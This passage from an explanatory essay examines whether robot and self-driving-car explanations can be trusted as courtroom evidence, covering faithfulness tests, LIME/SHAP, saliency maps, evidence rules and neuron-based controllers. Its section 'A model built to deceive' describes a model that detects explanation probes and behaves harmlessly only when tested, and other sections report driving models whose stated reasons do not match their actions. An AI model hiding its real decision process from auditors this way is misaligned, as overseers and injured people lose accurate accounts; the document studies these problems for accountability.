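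*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found even less influence. It gave four models five incompatible texts for one scene, in which a car accelerates through a green light: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, the car should speed up, it should turn left, or it should turn right. When the cameras were available, each model planned nearly the same path for all five texts. With the cameras hidden but the motion history available, OpenREAD began to respond to the text, and with both hidden it responded clearly. Alpamayo-1.5 never did. The paper states at one point that the text has little effect whenever either the cameras or the motion history are available, but this slightly overstates the result for OpenREAD.

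### Why the results for one model differ

Alpamayo-1.5 followed its text strongly in one study, moderately in another and not at all in a third. Part of the difference probably comes from the images. The model learned from real recordings, so the simulator's images were unfamiliar, and an empty road contains nothing to contradict a sentence about a pedestrian. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. They also placed real obstacles on the road while the text described it as clear, and concluded that the text's influence depends on how visually prominent the obstacle is.

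The null result has weaknesses of its own. It rests on a single scene, and the researchers compared the paths by eye. A difference of 35 centimetres, the average effect in the simulator, would be hard to see on a plot of a moving car's path. Strangely, the text had no effect even when it was the only information left. Perhaps the inserted text never reached the part of the model that plans the path. Nguyen and colleagues had ruled out one kind of editing error by reinserting each model's own text, which changed nothing in 24 experiments.

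A car behaves sensibly if it ignores a false sentence about a red light when its cameras show green. The text might still affect the car's actions at dusk, when the images are ambiguous. To explain the accident near the bins, an expert would therefore have to change the text while keeping the images from that evening.

### Removing the object that the reasons mention

In another experiment, Manalu and colleagues edited the camera images instead of the text. They used an image editor to erase objects given as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a stopped truck, along with their shadows and reflections. They erased between 104 and 164 objects per model and had the model generate a new explanation and path each time. If the truck was the reason for swerving, both the explanation and the path should change.

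The text passed this test, as none of the three models kept citing an object that had disappeared. But the planned paths did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck blocked the left of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before.

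The researchers also compared stated and planned directions in unedited scenes. AutoVLA's planned path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because the study judged direction by which side the path ended on, so a small nudge to the right on a road that bends left would count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's leftward and rightward paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests that most of its stated directions referred to real turns.

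A court could easily trust the wrong model, because a model's explanation can match its path even when the model would have driven the same way with a different explanation. AutoVLA's text nearly always matches its path, but changing the text has little effect on the path. Alpamayo-1.5's text has more influence on the path but describes it badly.

### Training robots to mean what they write

Developers can try to strengthen the link between a robot's stated reasons and its actions. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, found that reasoning learned only by imitation did not help under changed conditions, where success fell by 32.0 points, against 31.6 for a model that wrote no reasons. They therefore added training that rewards the reasoning and the movements together when the task succeeds. Alpamayo-1.5 also received extra training to align its text with its actions, and in the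 Uber study its text had three to five times as much effect as that of Alpamayo-R1, which lacks this training. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes checking whether the robot's movements match its written plan while it is running. If the robot chooses among possible movements by how well they fit the plan, the plan becomes a cause of its actions.

Foutter and colleagues point out that reasoning can improve a model's performance without being faithful. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links: from the image to the description of the scene, from the description to the justification, from the justification to the named manoeuvre, from the manoeuvre to the path, and from the justification to the path. An explanation counts as consistent only if all five links hold. They then rewarded a driving model for passing Pinocchio's checks as well as for accurate paths.

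On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of this model's explanations were consistent, compared with 57.5 percent for a model rewarded for reasoning like an expert and 43.4 percent for one rewarded only for accurate paths. This model's average path error was about 4 percent larger than that of the model rewarded only for accuracy. The team also added fires, falling cyclists and other hazards to 66 scenes. The new model both recognised the hazard and responded appropriately because of it in five scenes (7.6 percent), compared with three (4.6 percent) for Alpamayo-1.5, but these numbers are far too small to establish an improvement.

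Google's Gemini model supplied the labels for training Pinocchio and also graded the results, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. On a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges 87 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues note that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't guarantee it, because a consistent model may still compute its path without using the text. A manufacturer that trains for consistency alone may therefore get explanations that are more convincing but no more faithful. Anyone who offers such an explanation in court should have to swap the text and show that the path changes.

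### People give wrong reasons too

Courts hear people's reasons every day, and psychologists have found those unreliable too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported a test in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The share of shoppers choosing each pair rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 percent), so position clearly mattered, but nobody mentioned it. When asked directly, nearly all of them denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out their reasons from general ideas about what makes someone choose something, much as an onlooker would.

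Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers may have been right. They probably inspected the stockings from left to right and tended to favour the pair they had seen most recently. In that case, the order of inspection was the immediate cause and position only an indirect one. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately on what they are thinking about during a task, but are less accurate when someone later asks them why they did it.

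An experiment with a patient known as P.S. comes closest to the parallel design. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of his brain to treat severe epilepsy. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half, which controls speech, and a snowy scene to the right half. His right hand then pointed to a picture of a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He gave this reason for the shovel even though the half of his brain that controls speech had not seen the snow. One patient with a very unusual brain can show that this happens, but not how often it happens in other people.

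In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 ordinary people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 13 percent of the switches at the time, and 26 percent if later remarks count. The researchers called this failure to notice choice blindness. Many participants explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

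Careful questioning can help people detect the switches. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped participants describe how they had chosen. For those choices, participants detected 80 percent of the switches. The original experiment also involved a trivial choice between photographs of strangers, so its result does not show that people are equally unaware of their reasons for braking.

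### Cross-examination

Courts do not assume that people know their own reasons. An opposing lawyer can confront a witness with earlier statements, physical evidence, and other occasions when the same reason should have led to the same action. In the United States, prosecutors may not reject jurors because of their race and must give another reason if challenged. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Texas prosecutors had rejected 10 of the 11 Black candidates still eligible for a jury. The Supreme Court found that some of their stated reasons applied equally to white candidates they had accepted, and it ruled for the defendant.

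That comparison is a rough counterfactual query, since no two candidates differ only in race. With a robot, an expert can rerun the same moment with a single sentence changed. The robot does not remember earlier questions or adjust its account to fit them. For small controllers, the formal queries discussed earlier can cover every alternative in a stated range.

Questioning a robot is a poor way to find out what caused its actions, because its answers are the same kind of text as its stated reasons. Chembu and colleagues put 7,285 questions about causes to 13 models, such as what the car would do if the light were red. Across the models, correct answers had almost no correlation with accurate driving (−0.1). One model, ORION, answered 57 percent correctly, yet when the researchers described a changed situation and asked for a new path, it planned practically the same path in 98.7 percent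 of cases. The cameras still showed the original scene, which may partly explain this result, but a lawyer who asked ORION what it would have done could not rely on the reply.

The usual safeguards are also poorly suited to a robot's log. The American rule against hearsay, which excludes many statements by people who cannot be cross-examined, covers only statements by persons, so it would probably not exclude the log. The other side would have to ask for the experiments.

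In the case of the man by the bins, an expert could replay the approach and change "bins on the right" to "man kneeling on the right". If the robot then slows down, and merely rewording the sentence has no such effect, the original sentence probably contributed to the accident. If the robot keeps going, the sentence did not keep it moving, but the court need not disregard it. In the tests that erased objects from the pictures, the text matched what the cameras showed even when the robot's path did not follow the text. A sentence that mentions the bins but not the man is therefore some evidence that the robot had not distinguished him from them.

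## Can an explanation offered by one side in a dispute be trusted?

The people who explain a robot's decision in court usually work for one of the parties. Suppose an expert hired by the robot's company shows the jury the last camera image with a bright glow over the bins and none over the kneeling man. The man's expert shows the same image with the glow on the man's back. Both experts used published software, and neither altered the controller.

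*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this kind of situation adversarial because the provider and the recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. An engineer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation, but a company facing a claim has an incentive to choose one that makes its controller hard to challenge. Researchers developed the common explanation methods mostly for engineers.

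### Saliency maps

The glowing image is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it supposedly mattered to the output. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Other versions multiply this number by the pixel's brightness or average it over many noisy copies of the image.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they randomized the network's weights layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that explains the network should change drastically, because the network loses what it learned. In the other, they trained a network on randomly labelled images, so that it could learn nothing meaningful about their content, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

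Some of the methods produced much the same map regardless of the network's weights or training data. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the outline of a bird stayed visible in one type of map even after every layer had been randomised. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes maps that sensibly traced a handwritten zero even though the network could only guess the digit. Only two of the tested methods fully passed. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failures to edge detection, which finds outlines in a picture without using a network. A jury could easily take such an outline of the kneeling man as proof that the robot had noticed him.

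These results are from 2018, and some later methods do better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports maps that pass the weight test. They also pass a second test, in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels from the training images and train a new network on the altered images. The new network's accuracy fell sharply, as it should if those pixels were informative. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the weight test, applying it to a new kind of image classifier. It measured the similarity of the maps in two ways, and the two scores fell at different rates when the last layer was randomised. An expert who reports that a map passed the weight test should therefore name the similarity measure and show the maps.

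Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Even a correct map shows which parts of the picture the network was sensitive to, but not what it identified them as. If the map highlights the man's back, the controller may have responded to it as a person or as another bin.

### How LIME and SHAP compute their answers

LIME and SHAP are two widely used programs that rank a model's inputs by their influence on one decision, and neither needs access to the model's weights.

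Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016. It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula g to the results. For a camera image, it typically divides the picture into patches and covers random selections of them in grey. It chooses the formula that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

where z is an altered copy, f(z) the model's output and π(z) a weight that is larger for copies close to the original. The formula is usually a weighted sum, and LIME reports its weights as the explanation. It is a surrogate, but only for the neighbourhood of one decision.

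SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with baseline values for the inputs, such as typical ones, replaces them with the actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the resulting change in output. Because this change can depend on the order, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so in practice SHAP usually relies on shortcuts or random samples.

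We can do this by hand for the two-unit braking controller from the discussion of rule extraction. Its total is max(0, v − 0.4d) + 2 max(0, 10 − d), where v is speed and d is distance, and it brakes if the total is above 3. Suppose the robot is travelling at 6 metres per second when it detects a bin 9 metres ahead. The total is 4.4, so the robot brakes, and a cyclist runs into it from behind. The company wants to blame whoever left the bin there, and the cyclist wants to blame the robot's speed.

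The company's expert starts from a baseline of a robot standing still with nothing within 20 metres, where the total is 0. If the expert enters the actual speed first, the total stays at 0, and the actual distance then raises it to 4.4. If the expert enters the distance first, it raises the total to 2, and the speed adds the remaining 2.4. Averaging over the two orders, the expert credits speed with (0 + 2.4) / 2 = 1.2 and distance with (4.4 + 2) / 2 = 3.2.

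The cyclist's expert prefers to compare the robot with one that is edging past obstacles at 1 metre per second, 9.5 metres from the nearest object, which gives a total of 1. The same calculation now reverses the ranking:

| Baseline | Credit to speed | Credit to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still, nearest object 20 metres away | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Moving at 1 metre per second, nearest object 9.5 metres away | 2.3 | 1.1 |

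Both experts' results are correct. SHAP divides up the difference between the actual decision and a baseline, and each row of the table uses a different baseline. Lawyers should ask which baseline the expert used before they discuss the numbers.

LIME's results depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood the expert chooses. If an expert keeps the speed at 6 and tries distances of 8, 9 and 10 metres, the total falls by 2.4 for every extra metre. With distances of 4, 9 and 14 metres, the best straight line falls by only 1.6 per metre, so the bin's position appears a third less important. With images, the expert must also choose what to put in place of a hidden patch. Covering the kneeling man with a grey square might produce something that looks like a bin, whereas filling the gap with pavement removes him.

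### True counterfactuals that favour one side

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed another kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A program looks for the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different decision. It searches for an alternative x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + distance(x, x′)

where x is the actual input, y′ the output that the person would have preferred, and λ a number large enough to make the program reach it.

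The robot would not have braked if it had been travelling at 4.6 metres per second or less, which is 1.4 metres per second slower than it was. It also would not have braked if the bin had been about 0.6 metres farther away. Of these two explanations of the braking controller's decision, the cyclist will choose the first and the company the second.

The program has to compare metres with metres per second to decide which change is smaller. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that input usually varies. If the robot's speed usually varies by 2 metres per second, the change in speed counts as 0.7. On recordings from an open square, where distances vary by about 5 metres, the change in distance counts as 0.12 and is the smaller one. On recordings from a crowded market, where distances vary by half a metre, the change in distance counts as about 1.2, so the change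 in speed is smaller. Whoever chooses the recordings can therefore determine which change the program gives as the explanation.

Counterfactuals have an advantage over rankings in court because each one is a prediction about the controller that the other side can check with a single run. They can mislead by leaving out other relevant changes, so the best reply to a selective counterfactual is usually another counterfactual. The law often determines which alternative matters. In the case of the man by the bins, the relevant question is whether the robot would have stopped for someone standing, even if a smaller change elsewhere in the image would also have stopped it.

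### A model built to deceive

In these examples, the model is honest and only the settings vary. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the builder of a model can also deceive the programs directly. LIME and SHAP learn about a model by feeding it altered inputs, and many of these look nothing like real data. The team trained a detector to recognise them and combined it with two models:

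output = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) if x looks altered

The first model, f, was openly discriminatory and made all the real decisions. The second, ψ, was harmless and was used only when the detector flagged a possible test.

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. For the defendants, f predicted reoffending from race alone, while ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to reoffending. Applied to f alone, LIME ranked race as the most important feature. Applied to the combination of f and ψ, it ranked the made-up feature first in nearly every case, although the combination still decided real cases by race. The method also worked against SHAP, though less completely.

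A robot maker could do the same with images, since a street scene with grey squares is easy to recognise. This would be fraud, much like the defeat devices in diesel cars, and few companies would risk it for a lawsuit over a wrist injury. A misleading explanation is more likely to arise by accident. A network may respond strangely to grey squares because its training images contained none, and LIME would then give that response as the reason for an ordinary decision.

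Researchers are still working on defences, and *SHLIME* (2025) addresses the same attack on the same data about defendants. A simpler precaution is to use realistic alternatives, such as the edited camera images of Manalu and colleagues, which would be harder for a detector to distinguish from real ones. An expert with access to the code can also look for the detector itself.

### When the methods disagree

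A court might hope to solve these problems by requiring several explanation methods and trusting whatever they agree on. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) studied how often such methods agree. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 84 percent of whom had come across conflicting explanations in their daily work. They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and images.

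Suppose one method lists the man's back, the nearest bin and the kerb as the most important parts of an image, in that order, and another lists the kerb, the nearest bin and a lamp post. On two of the team's measures, the lists have a feature agreement of 67 percent, because they share two of three items, and a rank agreement of 33 percent, because only the bin has the same position in both. Krishna and colleagues found that methods often disagreed on such measures, and that data scientists had no principled way to choose between them. Many chose by personal preference or by which method was newer or better known.

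Agreement between explanation methods would not prove that their explanations are right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more, which lets the developer control how much they disagree. The paper presents this as a convenience for engineers and makes no claim about whether the explanations are right. A manufacturer that used this training could show a jury several matching explanations, but they would match partly because the model was trained to make them match.

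Bordt and colleagues argue that many different explanations unavoidably fit the same decision when a model is complicated, so the provider can pick a convenient one and nobody can detect it. Their argument concerns decisions about people, such as loans, for which a model uses dozens or hundreds of pieces of data. A camera image has many thousands of pixels, so the problem is probably worse for robots.

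They also point out that testing an explanation often makes it redundant, because an examiner who can run the model to check an explanation could test the model's decisions directly instead. This is a good argument for judging robots by reruns of the recorded scene. LIME or SHAP can still help an expert decide what to change in a rerun, and a misleading ranking would then only waste some time.

### How explanations affect the people who hear them

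Explanations can help people notice a bad model. In a 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25.

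Larger studies with ordinary people are less encouraging. In *HIVE* (2022), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested several kinds of visual explanation, including a saliency map, on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made participants more likely to believe the model even when it was wrong, and participants could not use them well enough to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. Those who saw a short formula could better predict the model's behaviour. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model's prediction for an unusual apartment was badly wrong, perhaps because they had too much information to take in.

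None of these participants was a juror or heard an opposing expert, who might have pointed out the error. The graduate students also saw examples chosen to reveal the flaw, while a party in a lawsuit would choose examples to hide one. Still, jurors will probably overestimate what a saliency map proves unless somebody shows them a conflicting map.

### What a judge can ask of the expert

In American federal courts, judges screen expert testimony before the jury hears it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to check whether an expert's method is reliable and listed factors they could consider. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not will help the jury, is based on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

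The *Daubert* factors favour a direct test of the controller over a ranking of its inputs:

| Factor | Saliency map, LIME or SHAP | Rerun with one change to the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Partly, for instance by randomising the weights | Yes, by repeating the run |
| Have other researchers reviewed it? | Yes, and many of them are critical | Yes, for some driving models and robot arms |
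| What is its error rate? | Unknown for real controllers, because nobody has a list of the true influences to compare it with | Measurable in part, by checking how often the unaltered scene reproduces the recorded movement |
| Do standards govern its use? | No binding ones for the baseline or neighbourhood | Few for editing images |
| Do experts in the field accept it? | They use it widely but dispute its accuracy | They routinely test software this way |

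The factors are flexible, and a judge may admit a SHAP ranking and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination. At a minimum, the expert should report how the ranking changes with other reasonable baselines, because the jury needs to know if, for example, speed and distance swap places.

The other side also needs to see the runs that the expert left out. Courts have begun to face this issue because experts now use chatbots. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) describes a lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion in Houston, in which an engineer hired by 3M asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". About 350 pages of his chat history came out when he was questioned before trial. The jury assigned 3M 30 percent of the fault in a $61.5 million verdict, though nobody knows how much the chats influenced it.

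A federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to hand over its expert's AI prompts because an expert's methodology is open to examination. That order is on hold until the district judge reviews it. The same reasoning would apply to an expert who ran SHAP with ten baselines and presented only one result.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a computer's output without one. For example, a company technician could print out a saliency map and testify only to having run the program. In 2025, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person.

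The proposal drew a lot of criticism. The Department of Justice argued that existing rules were enough, and Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* quotes the department's warning of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* lists further objections, including that the rule might cover routine evidence such as location data and that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. Lawyers who supported the proposal told the committee that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

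In May 2026, the committee revised the draft but did not send it forward. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the new version, which covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

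The draft's explanatory note is useful for robot cases even without the rule. It advises judges to consider whether the training data suit the case at hand, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to it. The note says that courts should usually find a system's output unreliable if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but that an expert could make up for the missing explanation by describing the training and showing a low error rate.

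Rule 707 would have limited effect on a dispute about the bins. Most parties would present SHAP through an expert, which Rule 702 already covers. A sentence in the robot's log, such as "bins on the right", might also fall outside Rule 707, because a human who said it would not need to be an expert. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents a different solution by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who would extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. A passer-by could then repeat in court what a robot had told him only if an exception to the hearsay rule applied.

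Outside experts who spoke to the committee in October 2026 struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would be more than three years before the rule could take effect. For now, judges must rely on the existing rules.

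### Trade secrets and access to the controller

An opposing expert can check very little without access to the controller. With only a printed saliency map, the expert can't try another baseline, randomise the weights or look for a hidden second model. The manufacturer may claim that the weights are a trade secret, and the makers of the analysis software may say the same about their product. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many of the best tools for detecting and analysing AI content are proprietary, and that their makers are reluctant to reveal the error rates, training data and validation studies that a reliability hearing would require.

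Secrecy is rarely a good reason to refuse access to confidential material, because access can be controlled. American judges can issue protective orders that allow only named lawyers and experts to see the material. A manufacturer worried about copying could let the opposing expert work on an isolated computer at the manufacturer's office.

Access to source code can reveal how a program handles data, as disputes over DNA software show. In 2016, a federal judge in New York ordered the city's crime laboratory to show a defendant's expert the source code of a program that matched DNA samples. The expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations in a way that users might not have noticed. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered similar access to another DNA program under a protective order. But in 2015, a California appeals court had let the maker of the second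 program keep its code secret.

Many questions about a robot can be answered without full disclosure. To test a counterfactual, an expert can submit edited images and receive the resulting movements while the weights stay on the company's computer. The company should have to prove that the network being tested is the version that was running during the incident, for example by matching its hash to the one in the robot's log. It should not see the questions in advance, since it could then prepare the answers. Randomising the weights, reading features or searching for a hidden detector requires more access.

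A neutral expert could do this work for both sides. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint one, and either party can question the expert before and during the trial. The expert could hold the controller, run both parties' scenes and publish every result. Judges seldom use this power, partly because American courts expect the parties to find their own evidence and because a jury may give too much weight to a court-appointed expert.

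Cost is a harder problem than secrecy. Running a controller with billions of weights takes expensive hardware, and an expert's fees could easily exceed the compensation for a broken wrist. In civil cases, a judge who appoints a neutral expert can decide how the parties share the fee, so the judge could make the company pay most of it. A regulator could also reduce the cost by requiring manufacturers to run a testing service for each version in use, where an injured person's expert could submit scenes for a small charge.

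## Can a controller made of living neurons be explained?

Experts can check most explanations of a robot's decision by running its controller again with one thing changed. A neuronal culture, a controller made of living neurons grown on a chip with electrodes, has no weights file to run, and its cells change during the test. Such controllers are still experimental, and the robots they steer do very little.

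### From rat neurons to a robot dog

In 2001, Thomas DeMarse, Steve Potter and colleagues described a "neurally controlled animat". They grew neurons from rat cortex on a grid of electrodes, and a computer turned patterns in the cells' firing into movements of a simulated animal. The computer then sent the cells electrical pulses that depended on how the animal had moved. Potter later built "hybrots", short for hybrid robots, which had physical bodies. MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) describes one the size of a coffee mug that slid around a pen about a metre wide on an apparently chaotic path. Its neurons were on a chip a few feet away.

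The Australian company Cortical Labs became known for DishBrain, a culture of brain cells that played the video game Pong. Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* reports that it contained 800,000 cells. Electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. According to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, the team followed correct moves with predictable pulses and wrong ones with random noise, and the cells improved within minutes.

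Brett Kagan, who led the DishBrain study, and his team wrote in their 2022 paper that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Fuat Balcı and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2023 that the results did not justify words such as "sentience" and "intelligence". Kagan's team answered that they had defined sentience narrowly, as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat with a learning function might come close to meeting that definition, so the critics had good reason to object to the word. The dispute did not settle how the cells selected a move, which is what an investigator would want to know.

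Cortical Labs now sells the CL1, a box that keeps about 800,000 human neurons alive. Customers can also rent one over the internet. In a recent demonstration, 200,000 neurons played the shooting game Doom clumsily, and their character died often.

In October 2026, the company showed a robot dog steered by human neurons. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that the cells directed it towards a target on a simple map. Kagan told Nield that robots already walk and run well but struggle to decide where and when to act. So the neurons presumably chose a direction while ordinary software moved the legs. *Crean un perro robot controlado por neuronas humanas vivas* (Infobae, 2026) adds that the dog works only in a simple, controlled setting and could not cope with a real street.

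BBC Science Focus' *Step aside, Futurama* (2024) reports that two Chinese research teams used a "mini-brain" to make a robot track and grasp objects and avoid obstacles. That would be considerably harder than making a robot walk to a target, but a news report is weak evidence that they did it.

### From a smell to a movement and back

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a study by Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, set out how such a controller works. In slightly simplified notation, each step t consists of

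uₜ = e(xₜ)

vₜ = bₜ(uₜ)

yₜ = d(vₜ)

bₜ₊₁ = g(bₜ, rₜ)

The encoder e turns task data xₜ into a pattern of pulses uₜ. The culture bₜ responds with electrical activity vₜ, which the decoder d turns into an action yₜ. The last line describes how feedback rₜ changes the culture, so the next input goes to a slightly different network. The culture's own firing can also change it, as can processes inside the cells when nobody is stimulating them.

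The team tested this with a simulated agent on a grid of six by six squares. The agent had to find food by its smell, and its sensor had only three readings: −1 if the smell was strongest to the left, 0 if it was strongest straight ahead, and 1 if it was strongest to the right or behind. The encoder converted the reading x into a pulse frequency

F = Fmin + (Fmax − Fmin)(x + 1) / 2

The culture received 4 pulses per second for "left", 32 for "ahead" and 60 for "right or behind". All the input electrodes, which were in the middle of the chip, delivered the same pulses at the same time.

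The decoder counted spikes, the brief electrical signals of firing neurons, in three other regions of the chip, which stood for forward, left and right. It chose the action whose region had the largest count relative to its normal activity. For example, if the "left" region rose from its normal 20 spikes to 30 and the "forward" region rose from its normal 40 to 45, the agent turned left.

The agent gained 2 points for finding food and lost 0.2 for hitting a wall. Other moves were scored by whether the smell became stronger. The culture received five regular bursts of pulses after a positive score and random ones otherwise. With the best settings, the stimulation for each move lasted two to four seconds and the feedback lasted twice as long. NVIDIA's 2016 car made at least 180 steering decisions in the time this agent took for one move.

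### What the cultures learned

Zhou and colleagues had to find out by testing which pulses worked. They tried 1,296 combinations of six settings, such as the strength of the pulses, on 26 cultures, which took more than 4,000 hours. They narrowed the combinations down to 64 and then to 12 that consistently led to learning.

The correct behaviour follows three rules: turn left for −1, go forward for 0, and turn right for 1. The table shows how often the chosen action followed these rules in an experiment with five rounds of 30 moves. Random choices would follow them 33 percent of the time.

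| Condition | First round | Fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of configurations | 39% | 53% |
| Worst 1% of configurations | 21% | 16% |
| Best 1%, with the three regions assigned to the wrong actions | 32% | 29% |
| Same settings, but no neurons on the chip | 7% | 9% |

The encoder and decoder stayed the same throughout each trial, and the chip without neurons achieved almost nothing, so the cells must have produced the improvement. However, Zhou and colleagues chose the best 1 percent by score, and luck may have contributed to those scores. Among the best 10 percent, agreement rose only from 35 to 42 percent. But the team reproduced the learning in other cultures with the same settings, which makes pure luck unlikely.

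One of the controls also shows what the cultures learned. When the researchers swapped only "left" and "right" in the decoder, agreement still rose, from 33 to 41 percent, so much of the improvement came from going forward at the right time rather than telling left from right. This explains the behaviour better than "the culture learned to find food", and the researchers obtained it from stored recordings, without any knowledge of how the cells were connected.

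The cultures also scored 18 to 25 percent higher than DQN agents, small artificial networks that learned the same task by trial and error from the same number of moves. These networks had only eight hidden units, although the team tried about 9,500 settings for them, and they needed at least four times as many rounds to match the cultures. The comparison gives some evidence of how quickly each learns from few attempts, but the task doesn't require learning, since a three-line program could have followed the rules every time.

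Zhou and colleagues also used SHAP, but they applied it to a separate model that predicted which settings would give good scores, not to the agent's moves. The maximum pulse frequency mattered most. That finding helps an engineer set up the next culture, but an investigator could not use it to explain why the agent turned left.

### Why nobody can repeat the decision

An expert can read every number that NVIDIA's steering network computes, but recordings from living neurons leave out most of what happens between the input and the output, because there are far fewer electrodes than neurons. Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* that the CL1 has about 800,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes, or one for every 13,000 neurons. The cultures in the navigation study started with at most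 200,000 neurons, and even that maximum is more than 3,000 per electrode. The Swiss company FinalSpark, which rents out small balls of brain tissue, connects each to just eight electrodes, according to Scientific American.

More electrodes would not make the decision repeatable, because a culture's state depends on everything that has happened to it. If an expert sends the recorded pulses again, they reach a network that has changed since the accident, and the test changes it further. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, even with two minutes between trials, they could not rule out that stimulation from one trial affected the next.

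The electrodes' readings can drift as well. Schottlender and colleagues had a single culture distinguish the handwritten digits 0 and 1, shrunk to 16 pixels. With 32 feedback electrodes, the system's best result was 87.6 percent correct in a session with stable electrodes and 83.3 percent when some of the electrodes drifted. If a culture behaved differently a month after an accident, an expert could not easily tell whether the cells had changed or only the measurements.

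The manufacturer also cannot keep an archive copy of the network. Cortical Labs freezes young neurons before placing them on a chip, so it can grow another culture from the same stock. But the new cells form their own connections, and the company lets them mature for 60 days before testing them. CNews' *Создан робот на основе искусственных человеческих нейронов* reports that Cortical Labs and partners in Singapore announced a cluster of 20 CL1 computers in August 2026. Each of these computers contains a different network, unlike robots that run the same software.

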